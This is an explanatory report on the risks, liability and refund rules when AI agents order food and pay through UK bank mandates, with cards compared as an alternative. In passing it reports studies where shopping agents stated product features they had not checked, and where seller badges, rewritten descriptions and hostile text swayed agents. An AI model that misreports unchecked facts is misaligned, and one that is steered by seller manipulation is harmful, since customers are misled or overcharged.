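The bank blocks a misread order only if the mistake pushes the total over its limit. If the agent orders two £12 pizzas instead of one, the bank pays the £24. If it orders three, the bank declines the £36 payment.

Small misreadings seem to be a common reason shopping agents fail. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) analyses an agent's failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In half of them, the agent found broadly the right product but chose the wrong size, colour or quantity. In another 15%, it bought from the wrong category. These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often an agent gets an order wrong.

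Agents do much better with a single clear instruction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked agents to choose from eight products while keeping to a budget, a colour or a brand. They ran 50 trials for each combination of task and product category, and the newest models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no errors. A group's pizza order is harder because it can combine several sizes, toppings and dietary needs.

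An agent that is good at finding what the customer wants can still add unwanted items. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compares agents built on models that anyone can download. The agent using Qwen3.5-35B achieved the shopper's goal most often, 66% of the time, but roughly one in nine items in its final baskets did not belong there (a precision of 0.89). Five agents that achieved the goal less often had more precise baskets. A shop that chose its agent by success rate alone could therefore pick one that buys too much.

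A final basket confirmation would help with both problems if it comes from the shop's ordering system. If the agent writes the summary, it could describe two small pizzas while the system charges for two large ones. The confirmation should list each item's size, quantity and price, the delivery address and the total. It could also mark anything the customer did not ask for, since people who order often may stop reading the whole list.

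### Duplicate orders

An agent may repeat an action that appears to have failed. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* describes a run in which WebShop rejected an attempt to buy a pillow cover. The agent kept pressing "Buy Now" until it had used up its 15 steps, and bought nothing. In a real shop, the same behaviour could produce several orders if the first order had gone through and only the reply had been lost.

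The invented mandate is weak protection against duplicate payments. Its monthly limit is twice its limit for a single payment, so a customer who has spent nothing that month could pay twice for any order the bank allows. The bank would allow two payments for a £24 order, or four for a £15 order. An additional limit of £30 a day would stop a same-day repeat of any order above £15.

The shop can catch duplicate orders better than the bank can because it sees the items as well as the price. Its software could compare each new order with the customer's recent ones and ask the customer to confirm a close match before requesting payment. It should ask rather than refuse, because the customer may want a second round for a party.

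Instant bank notifications are a useful backup. A customer would easily notice two alerts for £24 within a few minutes. The alerts arrive after the money has left, but perhaps early enough for the customer to call the shop before it starts making the second order.

### A dearer item from the seller's agent

A merchant's agent can cost the customer money without making a mistake. Suppose a group of four asks for enough pizza to feed everyone, and the agent suggests a £28 selection when a £21 deal would have been enough. The group confirms the order, the bank pays, and the food arrives as described. Asking the group to confirm the basket doesn't prevent the overspending, because the basket contains exactly what they agreed to.

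The shop could show the agent's suggestion alongside the cheapest option that meets the request. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because its agent is a sales channel, as Neely argues.

A personal agent could compare offers for the customer, but experiments suggest sellers can influence these agents too. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shopping site with eight product categories and eight listings in each. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. In another, the researchers generated 500 pages per category with random product positions, prices, ratings and labels. They also had a second AI model rewrite one product's description, and ran 200 trials before and after the change.

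| Effect on the buying agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a product with an "Overall Pick" badge, if 10% without it | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of choosing a product with a "Sponsored" label, if 10% without it | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price increase that the "Overall Pick" badge would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Average gain in market share from the new description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

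The third row matters most for a customer's budget because, by this estimate, a seller with the badge could charge Claude Sonnet 4's user almost twice as much without losing sales. The new descriptions had a less reliable effect. Three-quarters of the product and model combinations showed no statistically significant change, and the largest gain was 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover.

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. A later poster on the same project, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report in it that a product's position and the platform's endorsement still affected the agents' choices.

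How an operator configures a model also matters. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) studied 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. The agents searched more widely than human shoppers do. A product's position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to a lower reasoning effort, which means it reasoned less before answering. An operator that chooses that setting to save time or money may therefore make its agent easier to sway.

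An agent comparing restaurants could also easily miss a cheaper offer by accepting the first one it receives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, including Mexican restaurants, with AI agents representing both sides. Across five runs of each experiment, the buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third.

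Having more restaurants to choose from did not help either. The researchers measured customers' overall gain as the value of the orders that met their needs minus what they paid. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, this gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These percentages may not apply to today's agents or real restaurants, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and the businesses and customers were artificial.

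Hostile text can also mislead an agent, and Bansal and colleagues found that some models were much more vulnerable to it than others.

### An ignored allergy request

A spending limit does not protect customers from allergic reactions, because an unsafe pizza may cost the same as a safe one. Customers may also miss the mistake when they check the basket, because the name "vegan pizza" on the confirmation screen doesn't show whether the pizza contains nuts.

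Agents sometimes make the same kind of assumption. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examines 69 failed attempts by shopping agents. In 27 of them (39%), the main error was stating product features the agent had not checked. For example, an agent might call a product "pet-safe" after reading only its title. The study used a language model to classify the failures, and the products were not restaurant meals. Still, an ordering agent that guessed this way about nuts or milk could make someone seriously ill.

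The shop's software should check the customer's allergy against its recipe data before it accepts the order. If the data is missing or unclear, the agent should pass the question to staff. The kitchen also needs to receive the allergy request, because even a suitable pizza can touch another pizza's ingredients.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a related check for agents that have permission to buy without asking. A separate, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If the information is insufficient, the system makes the agent ask for confirmation before buying. For an allergy, the agent would have to explain what information is missing, because a customer who sees only "Confirm order?" learns nothing new about the recipe.

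### Someone else using the shop account

A mandate makes the password to a Papa Johns account more useful to an intruder. With an ordinary Pay by Bank checkout, the intruder would still need the customer's banking app to pay. With a mandate, they could ask the agent for food, and the bank would receive a normal request from the right shop.

The intruder could be a child using a parent's tablet or a former flatmate still logged in on an old phone. The agent may have no way to tell that a different person is typing.

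The shop may be the first to notice a suspicious order if it comes from a new device or goes to a new address. It could then require the customer to log in again, or to approve the order in the banking app, before it requests payment. These checks would not stop a child ordering to the family home, though the parent might learn of the order from a bank notification or the delivery driver. If the order was not legitimate, the customer should cancel the mandate in the banking app, then change the shop password and log out other devices.

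### The greatest possible loss

The limits do put a ceiling on how much money these failures can cost:

greatest loss = number of shops × monthly limit × number of calendar months affected

For one shop and one month, the result is 1 × £60 × 1 = £60. For five shops with the same mandate, it is 5 × £60 × 1 = £300. Because the limits reset at the start of each calendar month, the loss can grow faster than those figures suggest:

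| Period before the customer stops the payments | One shop | Five shops |
|---|---|---|
| One payment to each shop | £30 | £150 |
| One calendar month | £60 | £300 |
| Two days across a month-end | £120 | £600 |
| 31 January to 1 March 2027, which is 30 days | £180 | £900 |
| A calendar year | £720 | £3,600 |

These worst cases assume that the customer wanted none of the food and received no refund, that the account held enough money, and that neither the bank nor another limit stopped the payments. They also assume that each shop has only one active mandate and that the first month's limit was not reduced. An intruder could spend more if the shop account also has a saved card.

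A faulty agent at one shop could take only that shop's limit of £60 a month. The customer could lose £300 only if a problem affected all five shops, such as a thief discovering that the customer used the same password everywhere, or a personal agent ordering from every shop. That loss would also require at least ten payments, each of which could look ordinary to the bank. Instant notifications would give the customer a chance to stop further payments after the first.

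Smaller losses may last longer because they attract less attention. An unwanted £4 side dish on two orders a month would cost £96 a year, and the orders might never come close to either limit.

### What one confirmed order could test

If Faisal's account is right, the group gave the agent its dietary requirements and confirmed the basket before payment. The order could therefore have tested whether the agent understood a request, left out unwanted extras and accounted for dietary needs. The test was easy in one respect, because all nine pizzas were identical and the agent was unlikely to mix up sizes or toppings. Nobody has said whether the dietary requirements included an allergy.

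The confirmation also makes the result harder to interpret. If the agent first suggested the wrong food and the group corrected it, the final order would still look like a success. A fair test would record the agent's first basket as well as the one the customer approved.

The other risks need tests designed to provoke them. To test for duplicates, testers would have to interrupt the connection after the shop had accepted an order. To test for account misuse, they would have to have a second person order from the customer's account. To detect a push towards more expensive food, they would have to compare the agent's suggestions with the cheapest suitable basket over many conversations. To check the bank's refusals, they would have to request £31 under a £30 limit, try a different payee, and try again after cancelling the mandate.

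One order gives very little information about how often errors happen, even errors of the kind it could reveal. An agent that got half its orders wrong would still have an even chance of getting a single order right. If each order has the same independent chance of error, *p*, the chance of *n* correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at the 299th order. Testers would therefore need about 300 correct orders in a row to be reasonably confident that the agent got fewer than one in a hundred wrong.

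## Who bears the loss when an order or payment goes wrong

A customer who is charged for the wrong pizzas can seek a refund from the shop, which is responsible for the order, or from the bank, which is responsible for the payment. The bank normally has to refund a payment only if the customer did not authorise it, which can be hard to determine when an AI agent made the payment.

### When the bank must refund a payment

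*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* cover cards, Direct Debits and open banking payments. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must consent in the form agreed with the bank, and may do so through the shop or a payment initiation provider. A VRP mandate is consent to a series of payments. If the payer withdraws that consent, any later payment in the series is unauthorised.

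When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. TrueLayer must prove the same for its part of the transaction. A record that someone used the customer's card or banking app is not necessarily enough to show that the customer agreed to the payment.

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. For an unauthorised £24 payment reported at noon on Friday 4 December 2026, the refund would be due by the end of Monday 7 December. The bank must refund the customer even if TrueLayer was at fault, and can then recover the money from TrueLayer. The customer does not have to work out which firm made the mistake.

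Customers sometimes bear some or all of the loss from an unauthorised payment. A bank can deduct up to £35 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, such as a card. A customer who was grossly negligent in protecting their security details can lose the full amount. But if the payment was for goods ordered online, the customer normally bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A customer who did not act fraudulently also bears no loss from payments taken after they alerted the bank.

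The customer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account. Someone who sees an alert for a strange payment but waits months to report it could therefore lose the right to a refund before the 13 months are up.

Recent amendments have not changed these refund rules. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) lists two amendments, which let firms delay some payments by up to 72 hours if they suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying, and usually require firms to give 90 days' notice before closing an account.

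### Did the customer authorise a payment they did not want?

In the earlier example, a customer wants one £12 pizza, but Papa Johns' agent orders two. The bank pays £24 because the mandate allows up to £30 per payment.

The bank can argue that the customer authorised this payment. The customer named Papa Johns as the payee, accepted the £30 limit and proved their identity in the banking app. The law lets a customer consent to a series of payments, and this one met every condition the customer had given the bank. The bank never saw the customer's request for a single pizza, which went to the shop. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's clear instructions, even when a fraudster has deceived the customer into giving them. A bank could argue by analogy that it need not check whether a payment within a mandate is wise.

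The customer can reply that agreeing to let a shop take up to £30 for an order does not mean agreeing to every charge below £30. If the set-up screen described the mandate as covering "orders you place", a pizza that the customer never ordered would arguably fall outside the series. The customer could also rely on regulation 69, *Access to payment accounts for payment initiation services*, which refers to the payer's "explicit consent" to a payment made through a provider such as TrueLayer, since it is hard to find such consent to the second pizza.

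The bank has the better argument if the mandate specifies only a payee, amounts and dates, because those are the terms the customer agreed with the bank. The customer's case is stronger if the mandate's wording limits it to orders the customer has confirmed. A shop or provider that wants to give customers this protection could write that limit into the consent screen.

*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the UK law firm Ashfords, takes a middle position. It asks whether the agent acted within "the substance of the authority it was given", even if the payment passed every technical check. One of its examples is an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Ashfords argues that people would not trust agents if users had to bear the cost of every permitted payment, but that making providers cover every surprise could make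 useful automation uneconomic.

This is a sensible aim for new rules, but it is harder to apply under the current ones. The Regulations class a payment as either authorised or unauthorised, so a bank dealing with a complaint about the second pizza cannot treat the payment as partly authorised and refund £12.

Regulators have acknowledged the problem without settling it:

- **FCA:** In March 2026 it said it would consider whether agentic payments require new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). In November it told firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent and what liabilities could follow, as Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports.
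- **UK government:** Its July consultation asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It notes that the Regulations predate the development of AI.
- **Bank of England:** Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, named consent for multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones among the biggest issues, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

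The customer can take an unresolved complaint about the bank or TrueLayer to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and decides what is fair and reasonable in each case. The firm normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. The customer has six months from the firm's final response to go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman cannot consider a complaint about the pizza shop.

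Authorisation matters less when the agent belongs to the shop. If Papa Johns' agent adds an unwanted pizza, Papa Johns has made the mistake and received the money, so the customer knows where to complain. But if a personal agent orders two pizzas instead of one, the restaurant may have supplied exactly what the agent requested. The customer would then have to pursue the bank or the agent's operator, whose terms might exclude liability for mistakes.

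Ashfords warns that every firm involved may describe itself as a mere technical intermediary. It recommends that their contracts specify who covers a loss and who keeps the records, including the customer's instruction, the permissions in force and why the agent did or did not ask for confirmation. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that payment firms consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. These agreements would divide the cost among the firms but would not by themselves entitle the customer to a refund.

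### The routes to a refund compared

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, food must match its description and the shop must deliver it. The shop's duties are the same however the customer pays. The other routes depend on the payment method or on what went wrong:

| Route | When it helps | Amount and time limit | Does it cover a VRP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the shop | Wrong, faulty or missing goods, or an overcharge | Usually the price or the overcharge; six years to sue in England and Wales | Yes |
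| Refund of an unauthorised payment | The customer did not consent | Full amount, less up to £35 in some cases; 13 months | Yes |
| Refund of an unexpectedly large payment | The payee took an authorised payment whose exact amount the customer had not approved | Full amount; eight weeks | Probably not |
| Card chargeback | Non-delivery, a wrong amount or another reason in the card scheme's rules | Up to the amount paid; often 120 days | No |
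| Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 | Breach of contract or misrepresentation on a credit card purchase | Items priced above £100 and up to £30,000; usually six years to sue | No |
| Direct Debit Guarantee | The company or bank makes an error in a Direct Debit | Full and immediate refund, with no fixed time limit | No |
| Reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud | A fraudster tricks the customer into sending money | Up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100; 13 months | Yes, if it meets the fraud rules |

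A customer who pays by VRP therefore gives up chargeback, probably the most useful extra protection for a takeaway. Chargeback, which comes from the card networks' rules rather than legislation, lets a customer ask their card provider to reverse a payment. The shop's side can contest the reversal.

Section 75 makes a credit card company jointly liable with the shop, but it would not help with an ordinary pizza order. The £100 threshold applies to the price of a single item, so nine pizzas at £12 each do not qualify even though the order costs £108. A £200 deposit for a wedding band could qualify if the customer paid by credit card, but not if they paid from a bank account.

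The Direct Debit Guarantee does not cover variable recurring payments (VRPs), although they are similar to Direct Debits. The guarantee would help with a mistaken charge because the customer can get the money back from the bank before settling the dispute with the company. It covers payment errors, such as the wrong amount or date, but not complaints about the quality of the goods.

Regulation 79's refund for unexpectedly large payments looks well suited to an agent's mistakes. It applies when the customer approved no exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. But it covers only payments initiated by or through the payee, such as Direct Debits. A bank would probably say that a VRP is a payment the customer makes through TrueLayer. The customer could answer that the shop triggers each charge, as it does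 with a Direct Debit. The government could protect agentic payments without redefining consent by extending this refund to VRPs.

The fraud reimbursement rules cover deception but not ordinary mistakes. Someone tricked by a fake pizza shop into approving a mandate could have a claim. Freshfields explains that the sending and receiving firms split the reimbursement equally. A bank that applied the full £100 excess would pay nothing on a £60 loss, so the rules are much less useful for small purchases. Banks cannot apply the excess if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam.

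Under consumer law, an online shop must make sure that the customer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, or the order does not bind them. If a shop's agent took "sounds good" in a chat as permission to charge, the shop might therefore be unable to enforce the order. But the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not apply to food that spoils quickly, so a customer who changes their mind cannot return a correct order.

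### Nine pizzas ordered, nineteen charged

Suppose a group confirms an order for nine mini pizzas at £3 each (an invented price), or £27. Papa Johns charges £57 for nineteen pizzas, and the bank pays because this customer's mandate allows up to £60 per payment.

The group agreed to buy nine pizzas, so the shop owes it £30. If all nineteen arrive, the group can accept nine and reject the other ten. If it accepts all nineteen, it has to pay for them.

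A claim against the bank depends on where the error happened. If Papa Johns requested £27 but TrueLayer sent an instruction for £57, the payment was handled incorrectly, and the bank would have to correct the error before recovering the cost from TrueLayer. If Papa Johns requested £57, TrueLayer and the bank both did what the shop asked, and the group would again have to argue that its mandate did not authorise a charge for pizzas nobody had ordered.

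The case is also harder if the final screen showed nineteen pizzas and someone approved it without looking. The shop could say the group agreed to buy nineteen. The group could reply that it asked for nine and the shop's agent changed the number without saying so. The chat log would be the best evidence, and the shop holds it. A customer can request a copy of their personal data under data protection law, but the shop normally has one month to respond, so a screenshot taken at the time is quicker.

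If the shop refuses to refund the £30, the customer can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman, or make a small claim in court against the shop, though few people would go to court over that amount. If they had paid by card, they could ask for a chargeback for the incorrect amount.

### The right order never arrives

Here the customer authorised the payment, and the agent and the bank both carried out their parts correctly, so the bank has no duty to refund it.

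The shop is responsible for the food until it reaches the customer, even if the shop's courier loses it. If a dinner ordered for 7 p.m. never comes, the customer can usually cancel and demand a full refund if the delivery time was essential. A customer can easily argue that it was for a hot meal, particularly if they told the agent when the party started.

The payment method matters more if the shop refuses a refund or goes out of business. A customer who paid by card can ask for a chargeback for non-delivery, while one who paid by VRP may have to claim as an unsecured creditor, and unsecured creditors often recover little. That risk is small for a £27 pizza order from a large chain, but more serious for a deposit paid months in advance.

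### A stranger uses the customer's shop account

Suppose a thief gets into a customer's Papa Johns account and orders two £24 meals, and the bank pays £48 under the mandate. The customer has a better case for a bank refund here than in the dispute over the second pizza, because they ordered nothing. Ashfords similarly says that payments made by a criminal who compromises an account do not become legitimate just because an AI tool was involved.

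The bank could still argue that the customer had consented to a series of payments to Papa Johns and that these were two of them. But then the customer would be treated as having consented to payments made by anyone who got into the shop account. An ombudsman might well find that unfair, particularly if nobody had warned the customer that a shop password would give access to money in the bank.

If the payments were unauthorised, the bank would owe the customer £48. It would have little basis for deducting £35, because the thief used a shop password, which is probably not a payment instrument, and the food was bought online. The bank could seek the money from TrueLayer if TrueLayer was liable, and TrueLayer might have a claim against Papa Johns under their contract.

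The customer should immediately report the payments to the bank as unauthorised, and also tell the shop. The customer may also have a claim against Papa Johns, because a person is not normally bound by a contract that a stranger made in their name.

Who bears the loss could change if the order came from a flatmate who had often ordered with the customer's permission, rather than from a stranger. The shop could say it had reason to think the flatmate was still allowed to order, and the bank might doubt that the payment was unauthorised. The customer could avoid this dispute by removing the flatmate's access when the flatmate moves out.

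### How US banks treat access by third-party agents

Some US banks have written terms for a different arrangement, in which a customer lets an outside agent into their bank account. Citi (2026) added a section on this to its online agreement in November. The section cautions customers against using third-party agents to access their accounts. If they do, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorised, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. The same rule applies if the login details leak to someone else. Customers are also responsible when an agent misunderstands them or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

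Wells Fargo's wording is less sweeping. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms that took effect on 24 November, says the bank "may" treat requests through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Neely reports that the bank holds customers liable for everything their agent does until they tell the bank they have revoked its access. The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), had a similar rule for people a customer had authorised to use an account. That rule covered even transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

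JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* prohibit AI agents designed to circumvent restrictions on its systems. The bank has also said it will block agents from client accounts (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI agent authorises, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

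US law may limit what these terms can achieve. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) explains that banks can be liable for unauthorised or incorrect transfers under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, argues that these protections may not apply when a customer gives their payment credentials to someone who then makes payments the customer did not intend. That argument supports Citi's position on an agent's mistakes. Citi's position on leaked login details is more doubtful, because customers cannot sign away their rights under the Act and a thief who obtains the details is not someone the customer chose to trust.

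The Papa Johns trial used a mandate for one shop instead, which carries different risks:

| | Bank login given to an agent | Mandate for one shop |
|---|---|---|
| What the software can do | Potentially anything the customer can do online | Request payments to that shop |
| Maximum loss | Potentially the available balance and any overdraft, subject to the bank's own limits | The mandate's limits |
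| Effect of a leak | An intruder may get into the bank account | An intruder may order from the shop |
| How to stop it | Change the login details and tell the bank | Cancel the mandate |
| Who bears the cost of an agent's mistake | The customer, under Citi's terms | The shop, if its own agent caused the mistake; otherwise uncertain |

A UK customer who gave an agent their bank login could also lose protection. The Regulations require customers to take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, and a bank might treat sharing them as gross negligence. For a transfer that was not an online purchase, the customer could then bear the whole loss.

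Neely suspects that contracts will decide who can act for customers, and on what terms, well before regulators do. But a UK bank could not simply copy Citi's terms, because the Regulations prevent it from using a contract to remove a consumer's right to a refund for an unauthorised payment. A contract could still influence whether an agent's payment counts as authorised, since the bank and customer can agree how the customer gives consent. A clause treating a thief's payments as the customer's own would be much harder to defend.

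## Choosing between a bank account and a card for agent purchases

TrueLayer wants AI agents to pay from bank accounts rather than by card. When it announced the trial, it argued that the bank enforces the customer's limits, that nobody has to share card details, and that bank payments are cheaper, instant and good for competition. It has a commercial interest in all these claims. Visa and Mastercard have the opposite interest, and they are the source of most public information about their agent payments.

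### How an agent pays by card

An agent can pay by card without seeing the card number. The card network replaces the number with a token, a substitute that works only under conditions the network sets. Visa describes these steps for its system, Visa Intelligent Commerce:

1. The customer adds a card to an agent and proves their identity to the bank that issued it. They also create a passkey, a credential stored on their phone or computer that they unlock with, for example, a fingerprint.
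2. Visa issues a token that only this agent can use.
3. The customer chooses a product and approves the purchase with the passkey.
4. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials for a specific amount and shop. Visa compares the request with what the customer approved.
5. The agent passes the credentials to the shop, either through the ordinary guest checkout or through an API.
6. The shop requests the payment. Visa compares this request with the agent's, and the card issuer approves or declines it.

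If a customer approves a £25 order and the shop tries to charge £28, Visa's checks should catch the mismatch. A bank mandate with a limit of £30 per payment would allow the £28 charge, and neither method would detect an order for the wrong pizza if the price was correct.

Visa's check on the shop is harder than its check on the amount because the agent and the shop's payment processor may identify the same shop differently. Visa lists a way to link the two identifiers as one of the supporting pieces its system still needs.

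Before an agent can handle live payments through Visa's system, its operator must register it, test with artificial data and pass Visa's certification. A shop can also use the system for its own agent. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) is for businesses that have AI on their websites, so a chain like Papa Johns could have built a card version of the trial. The guide warned that the passkey service was in a pilot phase and might contain bugs, but by July 2026 Visa was reporting live purchases secured with passkeys.

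Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. Fourez (2025), Mastercard's chief digital officer, explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before giving it a token. The agent can then enter a temporary code in a shop's existing card form. The company that delivers the shop's web pages, such as Cloudflare, can check the agent's digital signature and block unknown bots, so the shop doesn't have to write new code.

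Shops that integrate more closely with Agent Pay can also receive a record of what the customer wanted, including the basket, the transaction limit and the period in which the agent may buy. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, a standard for tracing an agent's action back to the customer's authorisation. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* lists Google, IBM and the payments company Fiserv among its supporters.

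### Do bank mandates give the customer more control?

Card tokens offer several of the same controls as a mandate, and a few that a mandate lacks. The table's Visa entries come from Visa's own pages and from Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a guide to the same platform. "Not described" means that Mastercard's accounts of Agent Pay do not mention the control, though it may still exist.

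| Control | Bank mandate for one shop | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The mandate names the shop but no agent | Token works for one agent | Each registered agent has its own identity |
| Shop | One payee for all payments | One shop for each set of credentials | Not described |
| Amount of one purchase | Maximum | Specific amount | Transaction limit |
| Total over a month | Maximum, if the mandate sets one | Spending limits, but no monthly example | Not described |
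| Time | Optional end date | Not specified | Validity window |
| Basket | No information | Customer's purchase instruction | Basket contents |
| Customer's approval | Once, at set-up | Whenever the customer instructs the agent to buy | Passkey, in European tests |
| Changes | New mandate needed | Agent can update or cancel the instruction | Not described |

As TrueLayer says, the bank's limits work even if the agent malfunctions, but a card network's checks also take place outside the agent. The mandate's clearest advantage is that it limits total spending over a month. The three example customer instructions in Visa's guide each set a limit for one shopping task: school supplies for under $100, running shoes for up to $150 and a flight for up to $350. A monthly limit is more useful for an agent that orders lunch every Friday, because repeated small orders can add up to more than a single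 large mistake.

The approval step may matter more to the customer than either kind of limit. Visa's method requires a passkey when the customer tells the agent to buy, which gives the customer a chance to look at the purchase. A mandate removes that step, so the customer loses a chance to catch an error.

The argument about card details is weaker. It applies to an agent that types a real card number into websites, but card networks designed tokens to avoid that. When Revolut, a UK digital bank, tested an agent payment with Visa in France, a token replaced the card number and the agent never handled the card data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Bank Revolut and Visa Complete Passkey-Authenticated Agentic Payment in France*.

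Papa Johns' own agent would not have needed the card number either. If the customer had saved a card with the shop, the agent could have sent the shop's payment system a request to charge it, much as it did for the bank payment. With the mandate, the customer still wouldn't have to store card details with the shop's payment processor, but that benefit has little to do with AI.

### What a £25 order costs the shop

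There aren't enough reliable public prices to fully compare the cost of card and bank payments for a £25 order. Papa Johns has not published what it pays to accept cards, and neither Papa Johns nor TrueLayer has published the price of Papa Johns' bank payments.

The main cost of card payments is the merchant service charge, which the shop pays to its acquirer, the firm that handles its card payments. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees UK payment networks, calls it the crucial fee for a merchant in its *Market review into card-acquiring services* (2021). The charge covers an interchange fee for the customer's bank, scheme and processing fees for the card network, and the acquirer's own costs and profit.

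Only the interchange fee has a ceiling that applies to an ordinary UK purchase whatever the shop's contract. The law caps it at 0.2% for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards:

- **Debit card:** £25 × 0.2% = 5p
- **Credit card:** £25 × 0.3% = 7.5p

The shop pays more than this because the other two parts are added to it. A bank payment has no interchange fee, but TrueLayer charges for its service, and a commercial VRP can also carry a fee to the customer's bank.

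The PSR found that, since 2017, Mastercard and Visa have put up acquirers' core scheme and processing fees by 25% or more. The increases cost businesses £170 million or more a year, which explains why shops might want an alternative to cards. Those fees are only part of the merchant service charge, so the rise does not mean that a card payment costs a shop 25% more. The findings also do not show that TrueLayer is cheaper.

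The answer could also change with the size of the order. Suppose a shop pays 1% for cards and a flat 20p for bank payments, both invented prices. The order value at which the two cost the same is:

break-even order = flat bank fee ÷ card percentage = £0.20 ÷ 0.01 = £20

The bank payment would cost the shop 5p less than the card on a £25 order (20p instead of 25p), but 8p more on a £12 order (20p instead of 12p). A shop that sells mostly single pizzas should therefore ask for a quote based on its typical order.

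The customer may not gain anything when a payment costs the shop less. UK shops cannot add a surcharge for ordinary consumer cards, so the menu price is usually the same either way, and the shop keeps the saving unless it offers a discount. A customer with a rewards card could lose rewards by paying from a bank account instead. Mastercard also makes this argument. It wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of customers' chosen cards, which would preserve their preferences and rewards, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports.

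### Speed, acceptance, declined payments and refunds

TrueLayer's payments, which it calls instant, don't get food to the customer any sooner than a card, because a card payment can also be confirmed within seconds. They may get money to the shop sooner. Card takings usually arrive at least one business day after the payment. Going by the VRP timings that GoCardless gives, the shop might be paid no sooner than by card, or a day sooner, which can help a small restaurant's cash flow.

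Cards are clearly more widely accepted. An agent with a card token can pay through checkouts that shops already have, although Visa's live European purchases were all at participating merchants. A VRP mandate needs a shop, a provider and a bank that all support it. The FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025) lists the first approved uses for VRPs to organisations as utilities, financial services and government, so shops are not yet included. For now, a restaurant can offer single bank payments, each with its own approval.

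The two methods also fail for different reasons. A VRP may be refused because it exceeds the mandate's limits, while a card payment may be refused because the card has expired or the issuer suspects fraud. A credit card can pay when the current account is empty, which helps the shop make the sale but leaves the customer with a debt. Fourez says Mastercard's tokens improve approval rates but gives no figures. If one method is refused, a shop that accepts both can offer the other.

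Cards offer better refund protection through chargeback and, for some larger credit card purchases, section 75. The card networks are also starting to write rules for agents. American Express launched the first network-level protection for agent purchases in April 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Bank payments lack chargeback because of the agreements behind them rather than the way the money moves, so they could gain similar rules. Visa already sells a UK bank payment service with a formal dispute process.

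Hilali cites research in which 58% of consumers rated the ability to cancel a purchase within 24 hours as essential. But neither a mandate nor a card token gives customers that ability once the kitchen has made the pizza.

For a buyer who has both options, the type of purchase is a reasonable guide:

| Purchase | Likely better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular orders from one trusted shop | Bank mandate | Monthly ceiling |
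| A single cheap order | Either | Little money at stake |
| Purchase by an agent that compares many shops | Card token | An existing mandate covers only one shop |
| Deposit paid months ahead | Credit card | Better chance of a refund if the shop closes |

### Would bank payments increase competition?

The PSR's work supports TrueLayer's premise that the card networks need more competition. Its *Market review into card scheme and processing fees* found that Mastercard and Visa faced no effective competition and that businesses could not easily tell what they would pay. By July 2026 the regulator had issued final directions requiring both networks to make their fees clearer and improve how they set prices.

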